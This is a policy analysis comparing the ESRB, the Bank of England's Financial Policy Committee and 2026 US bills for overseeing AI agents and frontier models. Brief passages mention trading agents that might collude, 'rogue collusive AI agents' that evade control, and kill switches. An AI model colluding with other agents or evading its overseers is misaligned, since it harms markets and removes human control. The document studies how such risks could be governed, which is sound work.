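On December 2, 2021, the board adopted a recommendation on how financial authorities should respond together to a major cross-border cyber incident. The board called for a standing framework with named contacts, secure channels for sharing information, a common vocabulary and regular exercises. Regulators would need something similar if a fault spread through AI agents at many firms at once.

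The ESRB asked the three EU financial authorities to lead the work with the ECB, the national authorities and the ESRB itself. It wanted the framework running by January 2025, when the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on technology risks at financial firms, began to apply.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2021 | The board adopted the recommendation |
| July 16, 2024 | Deadline for the three authorities' final report on setting up the framework, which they met |
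| January 2025 | Target date for a working framework |
| July 16, 2025 | Deadline for their report on obstacles to the framework, which they also met |
| August 2025 | The board published its grade for the set-up: largely compliant |
| June 2026 | The board published its grade for the work on obstacles: largely compliant |

Assessors had earlier graded an interim report "fully compliant". The ESRB's *Compliance report on sub-recommendation A(1)* (2025) explains how the grade for the final report came about. The work on the framework counted for 90% and punctual, complete reporting for 10%. The assessors graded the first "largely compliant" and the second "fully compliant":

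0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.775

On the board's general scale, "largely compliant" means that only negligible requirements remain unmet. But the assessors wrote that they were "not fully convinced" the framework would be operational in January 2025. They thought the plan was well advanced on paper but less so in practice, and that the report contained too little about the role of national authorities. Under the standards they had written for this case, "minor doubts" about whether the framework would work led to "largely compliant", while "doubts" led to "partially compliant". The grade therefore depended on how serious the assessors thought their doubts were, and the lower grade would have produced a total of 0.55.

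The assessors shared their preliminary findings with the authorities during the review, but doubts about whether the framework would be ready in January 2025 did not become public until that August.

By the second assessment, the authorities had set up points of contact and held drills and a workshop, but they had not used the framework in a real incident. The ESRB's *Summary Compliance report* (2026) found nothing that prevented the framework from operating. However, the authorities' account of the obstacles was "rather theoretical" because they had little experience. The framework also lacked a clear legal mandate, and the assessors feared that the account was not detailed enough for the Commission to start work on a law to provide one. They asked for more resources, as they had the year before.

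After four and a half years, the recommendation had produced a framework that authorities had practised with but never needed. The framework is worth having, and perhaps nobody would have built it otherwise, but the two grades make it look closer to completion than the text of the reports does. One reason is that the recommendation asked the authorities to "start preparing for the gradual development" of a joint response and then to analyse what stood in the way, and they could do much of both by writing a report.

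### Why almost everyone complies

When authorities chose not to act on an ESRB recommendation, assessors accepted nearly every explanation. The ESRB's High-Level Group combined the grades from 24 recommendations and found that recipients complied fully in 61% of cases, largely in 16% and partially in 3%. In the remaining 20%, they took no action but gave reasons the assessors accepted. The board has found only one jurisdiction non-compliant, over a recommendation on margin calls, which are sudden demands for cash or other collateral from traders.

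These percentages can be misleading because the group counted each grade for each recipient as one observation, and the number of recipients ranged from 1 to 90. An easy request to 90 authorities would therefore count as much as 90 hard requests to one authority each.

Compliance with the board's guidance has been strongest on the countercyclical capital buffer, which banks build up when lending booms and can draw on when the economy turns down. In 2014 the board recommended how national authorities should set the buffer's size. Ten years later an assessment found every recipient fully or largely compliant, with no shortcomings serious enough to weaken policy, as the law firm A&O Shearman reported in *European Systemic Risk Board Assessment of Implementation of its Recommendation* (2024).

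The buffer authorities had a much easier task than those building the cyber framework. EU law had already created the buffer and required every country to name an authority to set it. The ESRB told these authorities how to do a job they already had, and outsiders can check the published buffer rates. For the cyber framework, the ESRB asked dozens of bodies to create something new without a clear mandate or enough staff. Both efforts ended with good grades, which suggests that the grades are a poor guide to how hard a request was or how well the result would work in a crisis.

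The High-Level Group credits the method itself, arguing that a recommendation prompts authorities to act and that the threat to their reputation may lead some to act before they receive one. Others may welcome a recommendation when they face political obstacles at home. This is plausible, and if it is right, compliance figures understate the board's influence because they leave out whatever authorities did to avoid a recommendation. But such early action is hard to observe, and all four members of the group held senior posts at the ESRB.

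The European Commission, which also has a vote on the board, concluded in 2014 that it was too early to judge the effect of most of the board's recommendations. It did see a "very tangible impact" from one that asked every country to set up a macroprudential authority, which all of them had done or were doing. However, the EU law on the new capital buffers also required each country to appoint an authority to run them, so the recommendation does not fully explain the change. As with the countercyclical buffer, the board's advice seems to have worked best when a binding law supported it.

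The board's membership may also explain the high compliance grades. Many of the authorities that receive recommendations have a seat on the General Board, and their staff help draft what it adopts. Since 13 votes can block a recommendation, one that half the national central banks intended to ignore would probably never pass. The compliance figures cover only the recommendations that were adopted. The High-Level Group warned that the wish for consensus can reduce the board's risk assessments to the "lowest common denominator", and its chart of the board's risk ratings from 2018 to mid-2024 shows few material changes.

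None of the people and institutions the Commission consulted in 2013 for its review asked for binding powers for the Board. This is weaker evidence against such powers than it seems, because those consulted included national authorities that would have had to comply with them.

The ESRB seems effective at getting willing regulators to take similar measures within a few years of each other, but there is much less evidence that it can persuade unwilling ones to act. Peer pressure would probably be even weaker on an AI council, because central bankers meet constantly and share a profession, while a medicines regulator and a telecommunications regulator may hardly know each other.

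### How the board acquired about 90 extra tasks

The High-Level Group thought the board could do more with its resources. It proposed stress tests of the whole EU financial system, closer attention to lenders and funds outside banking, and a fixed five-year term for the head of the secretariat. It also suggested that the board build networks of outside experts. Economists and finance specialists cannot assess some shocks that could destabilise the financial system on their own, and the group listed AI among these.

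All of this takes staff time, much of which already goes to duties under other laws. The group listed 47 instances in which EU legislation beyond the founding Regulation required the board to give an opinion, answer a consultation or otherwise take part. They ranged from limits on borrowing by investment funds to emergency restrictions on short selling. Because the secretariat had few resources, the group wondered whether all of these duties were necessary and asked for a review.

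In *Simplification of ESRB tasks through legislative amendments* (2025), the ESRB counted about 90 such tasks, probably because it divided them more finely. It scored each from 1 to 4 by its importance for systemic risk and proposed dropping or streamlining about 30. One of these was its role in the EU banking authority's 2014 guidelines on the crisis scenarios that banks use in their recovery plans.

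The board did not always score its tasks strictly. It is supposed to help with a report on funds that hold euro-area government bonds. The legal deadline passed at the end of 2021 without anyone asking for the board's input, yet the board gave the task the top score of 4 and proposed no change.

Ending or streamlining the 30 tasks would save only about two full-time posts, and changing internal procedures would free almost one more. So the extra tasks only partly explain why the secretariat is stretched. The board also cannot save those two posts by itself, because it must keep performing each task until the EU changes the law that imposed it.

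These tasks pile up because people drafting a law on funds or insurers can add a duty to consult the systemic risk body with almost no effort. The duty reassures anyone who worries about wider effects, and the work falls to an advisory body that cannot refuse it. Reopening a law just to delete one consultation is rarely worth a legislature's time.

A council on AI agents would be more exposed to mandatory consultations than the ESRB, because health, transport and consumer laws, as well as financial laws, could require its opinion. Its founding law could limit the burden by ending each duty to consult the council after a few years unless the legislature renewed it, or by letting the council decline requests that have little to do with systemic risk.

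## What does the Bank of England committee's power of direction add?

The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) of the Bank of England can order a regulator to act. The European board cannot do this, and the US council can do it only in narrow cases. The FPC has had the power since April 2013 but has seldom used it, relying mostly on recommendations. If regulators follow those recommendations because an order could come next, a supervisor for AI agents should have the same power. Copying the power alone would achieve less if regulators comply because of who sits on the committee.

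### Who sits on the committee

The FPC normally has thirteen members, twelve of whom vote, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* page. Six voting members are Bank officials: the Governor, who chairs the committee, four Deputy Governors and the executive director for financial stability. Five are outsiders whom the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, appoints for their experience. The other is the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates markets and how financial firms treat their customers. The non-voting member is a Treasury official.

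Britain's other main financial regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. It is part of the Bank, and one of the Deputy Governors runs it. So the FPC's members include the heads of both regulators it can direct.

In *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*, Bennett, Coppins and colleagues (2024) explain this mix by what each member knows. Several members also sit on the Bank's committees for interest rates, bank supervision and payment systems, so they can pass on what supervisors see inside firms. The outsiders come from finance, universities and policymaking abroad, and can question a view that everyone at the Bank shares. The FCA's chief executive knows the markets and funds that the Bank does not supervise. Sitting on the committee also lets the chief executive, who would have to carry out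 a direction to the FCA, argue against it before the vote.

The chair must seek consensus. If that fails, members vote, and the chair has a second, casting vote in a tie. The six Bank officials can therefore always win if they agree, since the five outsiders and the FCA's chief executive could at most force a tie, which the Governor would break as chair. The FPC can make its strongest decisions with much less agreement than the US council, which needs two thirds of its members for a designation.

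Ministers and civil servants cannot hold the appointed seats, but the government still has some influence. Each year the Chancellor sends the FPC recommendations, and the committee must give reasons if it does not follow them. In his December 2025 reply, the Governor reported that the FPC had loosened a mortgage limit, which should help the government's aim of wider home ownership (Bailey, 2025). The FPC had also lowered its benchmark for bank capital from about 14% to about 13% of risk-weighted assets, which he explained on technical grounds such as better measurement of risk. A new government can shift the committee's emphasis through these recommendations, but unlike a new US administration at the FSOC, it does not bring in a new chair.

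### From public warnings to binding orders

The FPC's mildest tool is publicity. Before Britain left the European Union, for example, the committee kept a public checklist of what governments and firms still had to do to avoid disrupting financial services. Bennett and colleagues note that warnings alone had not always been enough before the 2008 crisis, so Parliament also gave the committee formal powers.

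| Power | Who can receive it | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| General recommendation | Anyone, including the Treasury and other regulators | Nothing |
| Comply-or-explain recommendation | The PRA and the FCA | Act as soon as reasonably practicable, or give written reasons for not doing so |
| Direction | The PRA and the FCA, on listed matters only | Act as soon as reasonably practicable, and report on progress |

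General recommendations have the widest reach. Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, the FPC could in principle send one to an AI model developer, who could ignore it. Recommendations to the Treasury are more useful, because the Treasury can extend regulation to a new activity or let the PRA demand information from more firms.

Comply-or-explain recommendations can cover any part of the two regulators' work. If a regulator refuses one, the FPC normally has to publish the reasons in the record of its meeting.

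Directions cover much less. By September 2024, Parliament had allowed them on three subjects:

- extra capital that banks must hold against lending to particular sectors
- the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures without adjusting for how risky they are
- mortgage limits, based on the value of the home, the borrower's debt relative to income or, for landlords, rent relative to interest payments

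The FPC also sets the countercyclical capital buffer rate itself every quarter, which gives it more control over the rate than directing a regulator to set it would. It used this power in March 2020 to free up bank capital.

The committee cannot add to the list of measures it can direct a regulator to take. To add one, the Treasury drafts an order that describes the measure and names the regulator it applies to, consults the committee, and gets the approval of both Houses of Parliament. In an emergency, the Treasury can make the order at once after consulting only the Governor, but the order lapses after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approve it. An order can also exempt the regulator from its usual duty to consult the public on new rules.

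### What a direction cannot do

Even if the Treasury and Parliament had added backup AI models to the list, the *Bank of England Act 1998* would limit what the FPC could order if it wanted payment firms to keep a second model ready.

The FPC could direct the FCA to apply the measure to all the payment firms it regulates, or to those above a certain size, but not to a single named firm. The same restriction applies to the FPC's recommendations to the two regulators. This restriction protects firms from being singled out, which was a common complaint about US designations, and leaves decisions about each firm to the supervisor who knows it. The Act sets no minimum number of firms for a group, so a very narrow description might fit only one.

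The direction also could not set the means or the deadline. The FCA would decide whether to write a general rule or impose requirements firm by firm, and whether to consult first, according to the official notes to the *Financial Services Act 2012* (2012). This protects the regulator's judgment about what works in its own industry, and often the public's chance to comment. The FPC can limit delay by setting dates for progress reports and attaching comply-or-explain recommendations on method and timing. But the FCA would only have to comply "as soon as reasonably practicable", which is a loose standard for a fault that spreads in hours.

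A direction cannot require a regulator to act beyond its powers, which is the limit that matters most for AI. This limit protects Parliament's control over who is regulated. A direction would cover neither a payment firm without authorisation under Britain's main financial services law nor the developer of the shared model.

Within those boundaries, a direction can make a regulator's existing powers easier to use. The PRA may write a rule only if the rule is necessary or expedient for its objectives, and it can count the FPC's direction as a reason to think so. A willing regulator might therefore welcome a direction, especially if it expected a firm to challenge the rule in court.

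The committee must publish its reasons for a direction and reconsider the direction every year. It must also publish an estimate of the costs and benefits, unless an estimate is not reasonably practicable. Parliament thus settled in advance whether the committee must consider costs, an issue that helped MetLife win its case against the US council.

### The 2014 mortgage limit

The FPC's best-known intervention was a recommendation. In June 2014, it asked the PRA and the FCA to ensure that no more than 15% of a lender's new residential mortgages were for 4.5 times the borrower's income or more (at least £225,000 for someone earning £50,000). The PRA responded with rules and the FCA with general guidance.

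Under the limit, a bank could still lend five times income to a promising young doctor, as long as it did not make too many such loans. The FPC was worried that many heavily indebted households might cut their spending at the same time. A limit on dependence on AI models could likewise cap the share of critical tasks that a firm runs on one model, without banning the model.

Limits on each firm can also hold the whole system below the level the committee is willing to accept. In 2025 the FPC changed its recommendation so that individual lenders could make more high loan-to-income mortgages. The PRA let lenders apply to have their own limits lifted, and a number of them did. The share of these mortgages across all lenders rose to 11.5% in the last quarter of 2025, still well below the 15% the committee accepts, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting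 on 27 March 2026* (2026). On April 1, 2026, the two regulators opened a consultation on implementing the change.

### The 2022 pension fund crisis

Many British pension schemes promise their members fixed benefits, and use liability-driven investment (LDI) funds to keep their assets in line with those promises. The funds borrow money to hold more government bonds, known as gilts. When gilt prices fell sharply in September 2022, lenders demanded more collateral. The funds sold gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down further and led lenders to demand still more collateral.

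The FPC recommended that the Bank step in, and the Bank bought about £19 billion of gilts in less than three weeks. The purchases stopped the spiral but left the funds as fragile as before. Other authorities were responsible for making the funds hold more cash, and the FPC could not direct any of them. The Pensions Regulator oversees the schemes that invest in the funds, and many of the funds were based in Ireland and Luxembourg, under regulators there.

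The FPC therefore recommended that The Pensions Regulator work with the FCA and regulators abroad to keep the funds resilient. The Pensions Regulator had no legal duty to comply or explain itself, but it acted. By March 2023, the FPC had called for the funds to be able to withstand a rise in gilt yields of at least about 2.5 percentage points. It also recommended that The Pensions Regulator's remit include financial stability on a continuing basis. The regulator could not give itself that remit, so this recommendation depended on the government.

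The new buffers were partly tested in 2026, when the yield on ten-year gilts rose by 0.74 percentage points after war broke out in the Middle East. The LDI funds withstood the rise, and the Bank of England gave some of the credit to the measures taken since 2022. The rise was less than a third of what the funds should be able to survive, so it is weak evidence of how they would cope with a shock on the scale of 2022.

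The committee's lack of power to direct The Pensions Regulator did not prevent reform after the crisis, when the regulator had just seen the schemes it protects come close to disaster. The power would matter more before a crisis, when a regulator without a financial stability remit has little reason to impose costs on its schemes for the sake of the gilt market. Regulators of hospitals or telephone networks would be in a similar position if a committee asked them to guard against an AI failure that had not yet happened.

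### Does the power matter when the committee does not use it?

The usual defence of a rarely used power is that its existence changes behaviour. On this view, a regulator accepts the FPC's recommendation because refusing would bring a direction. This is at least consistent with the FPC's record, since Bennett and colleagues count 24 recommendations between 2013 and September 2024, and directions have been much rarer. The clearest example of a direction is from 2015, when the FPC required the PRA to apply a minimum leverage ratio to the largest banks.

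But the mortgage and pension cases are poor evidence for the theory. In June 2014 the FPC had no power to direct anyone on mortgages. Parliament granted that power only in 2015. The PRA may have expected it to come soon, so the threat of an order could still have played some part. But the Pensions Regulator also acted, even though it faced no prospect of an order.

Membership seems a better explanation for the PRA. Its head helps write the FPC's recommendations, and its parent institution holds half the committee's votes. The US council also includes the regulators it advises but has persuaded them to adopt few rules, so membership alone is not enough. The difference may be that the PRA is part of the Bank, while the US agencies are separate institutions with their own boards, budgets and relations with Congress.

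Cooperation is normal even on matters where the FPC could give an order. In July 2026, the FPC and the PRA announced that they would consult together on changes to the leverage ratio. Take a bank that does all its lending in Britain and has a systemic buffer of 2% in the ordinary capital rules, with the countercyclical buffer also at 2%. Its leverage requirement would change as follows:

Current: 3.25 + (0.35 × 2) + (0.35 × 2) = 4.65%

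Proposed: 3 + 0.25 + (0.5 × 2) = 4.25%

The proposal removes the countercyclical part, gives more weight to the systemic part, and splits the minimum so that the committee can release some of it in a crisis. The Bank expected a smaller reduction, of about 0.2 percentage points, across all the large banks after allowing for stress tests.

Some members feared the change would encourage too much borrowing in financial markets, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026). Most thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, but the committee agreed to study the problem further with the PRA before its next quarterly meeting. Any direction that follows would give legal force to a policy that the PRA helped design.

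The power may still matter, because the FPC and the PRA may cooperate so easily partly because both know the FPC would win a dispute. A fairer test would compare refusals of recommendations on listed and unlisted matters. The FPC's duty to publish refusals makes this comparison possible, although a couple of dozen recommendations are too few to settle much. The power could well be more useful to an AI committee than it is to the FPC, because the committee would not share a parent institution with the regulators under it.

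### What the committee has said and done about AI

In April 2025, the FPC published a report describing four ways AI could threaten financial stability: its use by banks and insurers, its use in trading, dependence on AI providers, and cyberattacks. Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this in a letter published in April 2026, pointing to its scenario analysis and simulations, including work on whether AI agents would trade as a herd (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)).

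By then the FPC had reviewed the evidence again, at its March 2026 meeting, and found little sign that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending, insurance underwriting or trading. One reason was that firms considered the systems too hard to interpret and predict. The committee expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly, because a firm that deploys an agent does not bear all the harm if the agent makes payment fraud easier or markets more volatile. It asked the Bank and the FCA for more analysis of agents in payments and financial markets, but this request did not require firms to change anything.

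In June the committee discussed the most capable AI models, which can find and exploit software flaws faster than firms can fix them. It warned that the fixes could also become a systemic risk, because hurried changes to connected services cause errors and outages. It endorsed a May statement from the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury on what firms should do, and stressed the need to put the UK regime for critical technology suppliers into operation.

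Four days after that meeting, FPC member Sarah Breeden described stronger options. According to Seers, the Bank was considering whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. It was also considering circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that another member, Jonathan Hall, warned in November that trading agents might collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity.

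In a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Agents with "conditional autonomy", a separate category, were in use at 22% of firms, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These figures do not measure how much money the agents move. The FPC concluded in November that agents still had a limited role in systemically important functions, and it called for safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

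The committee also warned that, even if every agent did what its owner wanted, agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. The Bank is studying a related problem with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Their Project Logos puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in simulated markets. In its November report, the Bank of England said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents.

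Much of the FPC's attention to AI goes to the financial risks of the investment boom. The November report estimated that large technology firms would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). The committee has long experience with this sort of debt but much less with how AI agents behave.

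The FPC can give directions on three subjects, none of which covers AI agents. A kill switch for trading would be fairly easy to add, because the FCA regulates exchanges and the Act already allows directions that apply to them. Once the Treasury and Parliament had added it, the FPC could direct the FCA to make every exchange adopt a switch, though it could not set the date. The emergency route could give the FPC this power within a day or so, but exchanges would still have to build and test the switch, so an order made after agents had started to misbehave would come too late to help much.

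## What would a dedicated AI agency be, and who argues for and against one?

The Bank of England's committee can direct only regulators, and few AI developers have a regulator. A dedicated agency could act on those developers directly, but Congress had not created one by early December 2026. Three bills under consideration at that time would create one, and they differ most in how much the agency could forbid.

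### Proposals before 2026

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for a licensing system under an independent oversight body.

At the end of 2024, a bipartisan group of U.S. senators proposed a more limited plan. Their bill, S. 5616, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier models, the advanced chips that developers train them on, and the cloud services that rent out computing power. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

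Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with a bill to set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. The bill would have barred developers from deploying an advanced system until they complied with the programme's requirements, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). It left the choice of a permanent regulator for later, giving the department 360 days to send Congress a plan for federal oversight that could include licensing or a new agency, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

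### What the 2026 proposals would create

In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have written the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards body, into law. The legal research group LawAI called CAISI's proposed role "quasi-regulatory", because the center would have run a system of private audits as well as developing voluntary standards.

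Obernolte and Trahan put the draft's main ideas for frontier developers into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July. Trahan published a revised version in November. Two stricter proposals followed within days of each other in December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer proposed the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act.

| Proposal | Body in the Commerce Department | Whom it covers | What the government could order | Status in early December 2026 |
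|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | CAISI, under a director whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | Frontier developers, with most duties on those earning over $500 million | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Discussion draft, overtaken by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | An Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | Frontier developers, in three tiers | The same, plus temporary suspension of a model in an emergency | Introduced July 23 |
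| FRONTIER Act (November) | An Office of AI Security | Frontier developers | Outside evaluations and the blocking of dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised version, without Obernolte's formal support |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator | Developers of advanced models | No release without approval | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | CAISI, with some powers held by the Commerce Secretary | Frontier developers | Compliance with government safety standards, limits on the growth of capabilities, and the blocking of a release | Discussion draft, text published by December 2 |

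*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three current bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them, while the other two bills would leave testing to private organisations. It would also let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Together, these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once.

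Other bills would give the job to other departments. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

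None of these bills was close to becoming law. In June the House Science Committee approved a separate bill by Obernolte to put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that no AI bill that had cleared a committee that summer had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

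The prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, because Democrats lead all three current proposals. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that would handle such a bill, published six principles for AI legislation in October (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). A bill would still need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

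### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

The July FRONTIER Act shows in most detail how such an agency might work. It applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. All such developers must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, two higher tiers depend on a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

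- Above $50 million in revenue and with at least $1 billion in AI spending, a company must also publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for an independent audit each year.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and with at least $10 billion in AI spending, it must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor that the Commerce Department licenses. The IVO can see the company's unredacted records at any time.

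The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Under Secretary raise these thresholds but not lower them. This would protect small companies from a regulator that keeps expanding. But if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power, as they have done repeatedly, the regulator could not lower the thresholds to keep dangerous models covered.

The IVO must judge whether a company's precautions are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model produces $20 billion of benefits a year but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The two sides balance when the yearly chance of disaster is:

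$20 billion ÷ $1,000 billion = 2%

The model passes if the chance is 1% and fails if it is 3%. No established method can tell those two figures apart for a new AI model, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions. The MetLife judge faulted the US financial council for not estimating the likelihood of distress. Under this bill, private assessors would continually have to make a harder estimate.

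### How an emergency order would work

Under the July bill, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent to allow it.

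A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and needs a written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

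This is far more than the US financial council can do with its two-thirds votes. One official could stop a model without consulting another regulator. The drawback is that the same section would be the federal government's only means of restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary hesitated, a financial or health regulator that saw the danger more clearly could not restrict the model on that ground.

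### Would the agency watch agents or only models?

Worry about AI agents acting together helped produce these bills. On September 13, 2026, Schiff (2026) warned in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Three days later, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders about a summer "wave of multi-agent AI incidents".

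The July FRONTIER Act nevertheless defines catastrophic risk in terms of one model and one incident. The term means a foreseeable risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The model must also have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

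If 1,000 payment firms ran their agents on one shared model and a fault made each firm's agents pay $2 million to the wrong suppliers, the total would be $2 billion, twice the threshold. But the bill does not define an incident, so lawyers could argue over whether this was one event or 1,000. More importantly, an accidental payment error is not a weapon, a crime or an escape from control, so the loss would probably fall outside the definition whatever its size.

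Trading agents would fit even less well. A systemic supervisor exists to prevent failures such as a stock market crash set off by agents from ten developers. But the bill excludes any fall in the value of shares from its definition of property damage, so such a crash might cause no damage that counts. Each developer could also argue that its own model had not "materially" contributed, since the crash needed all ten.

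The definition does cover agents that conspire to escape human control or attack other companies' computers, and the summer incidents seem to have been closer to this. The Under Secretary would also receive incident reports from every frontier developer and could compare them for signs of a common fault. The Great American AI Act would have directed CAISI to evaluate AI systems and monitor AI progress, a mandate broad enough to include research on interactions (Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*). But neither summary from the sponsors lists a duty to do that work, and an agency with many deadlines tends to put optional work last.

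The December bills would give the government more power over developers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a reason to test their agents alongside other companies' systems. But in their comparison, Hashim and colleagues describe evaluations, standards and approvals for models, and no duty in any of the three bills to monitor how agents from different developers affect each other.

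Adding such a duty would take little drafting. The agency would need an instruction to look for correlated failures, and authority to find out which important services depend on which models. It could learn much of this by asking a handful of developers for their customer lists, whereas a council would have to survey thousands of banks, hospitals and shops. The lists would miss firms that download an open model and run it on their own computers, because the developer often doesn't know who they are.

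### A regulator inside a department

Placing the agency in the Commerce Department has practical advantages. CAISI already tests AI models there, and a new law can build on its staff and its relations with developers. The department also runs export controls on advanced chips.

The disadvantage is that the regulator would answer to a politician. An under secretary normally needs the Senate's approval, but under the July FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary alone would appoint this one. The president can dismiss the Secretary at any time. The regulator's priorities could therefore change with elections, as the US financial council's have under successive Treasury Secretaries. They might change even more, because the Treasury Secretary shares the vote on the council with nine other members.

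*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the July bill created the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions but relied on the Under Secretary to write the rules, license the IVOs and receive the reports. Trahan's November revision at least provides for an Office of AI Security.

Commerce's mission is also a problem, because the department exists largely to help American companies grow and sell abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission once had both roles, promoting and regulating nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up, partly because critics thought that promotion had weakened its attention to safety. An independent commission would avoid that conflict and be harder for a president to redirect, as Blumenthal and Hawley intended in 2023. The main 2026 bills all gave up that independence.

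### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of dedicated body, which the AI industry would pay for. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private non-profit that regulates American brokerage firms. The Trump administration discussed an arrangement of this kind in July 2026.

Although FINRA is a self-regulatory body, nearly every brokerage that deals with the public must belong to it. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them, and it is funded mostly by their fees. The SEC, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI version could require every frontier developer to take the same tests without waiting for the government to build a large staff.

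Opponents of self-regulation argued that companies should not have the final word. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in Office of Rep. Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The September coalition asked Congress to give "the government, not AI companies" the power to set binding standards. A defender of Hassabis's idea could answer that FINRA's rules are binding and backed by the SEC.

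The SEC already existed when brokers formed FINRA's predecessor in the 1930s, but AI has no equivalent agency. Courts have also limited what a private regulator can do alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling one brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the case. Congress would therefore still have to create or choose a government overseer for AI, and the industry body would add to that agency instead of replacing it.

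The number of firms also affects a regulator's independence. FINRA has thousands of members, so no single brokerage can easily dominate it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier AI laboratories at roughly five. If those five paid for the regulator, losing the support of one could cost it a fifth of its income.

None of the three current bills would create a single industry body. The White House's SI Force, which deals with advanced AI, gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside auditors. The bills' private verification organisations keep part of the FINRA model, but a brokerage cannot choose a more lenient alternative to FINRA. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could choose among competing assessors and would pay the one it picked. Before the 2008 crisis, banks similarly chose and paid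 the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings turned out to be far too high.

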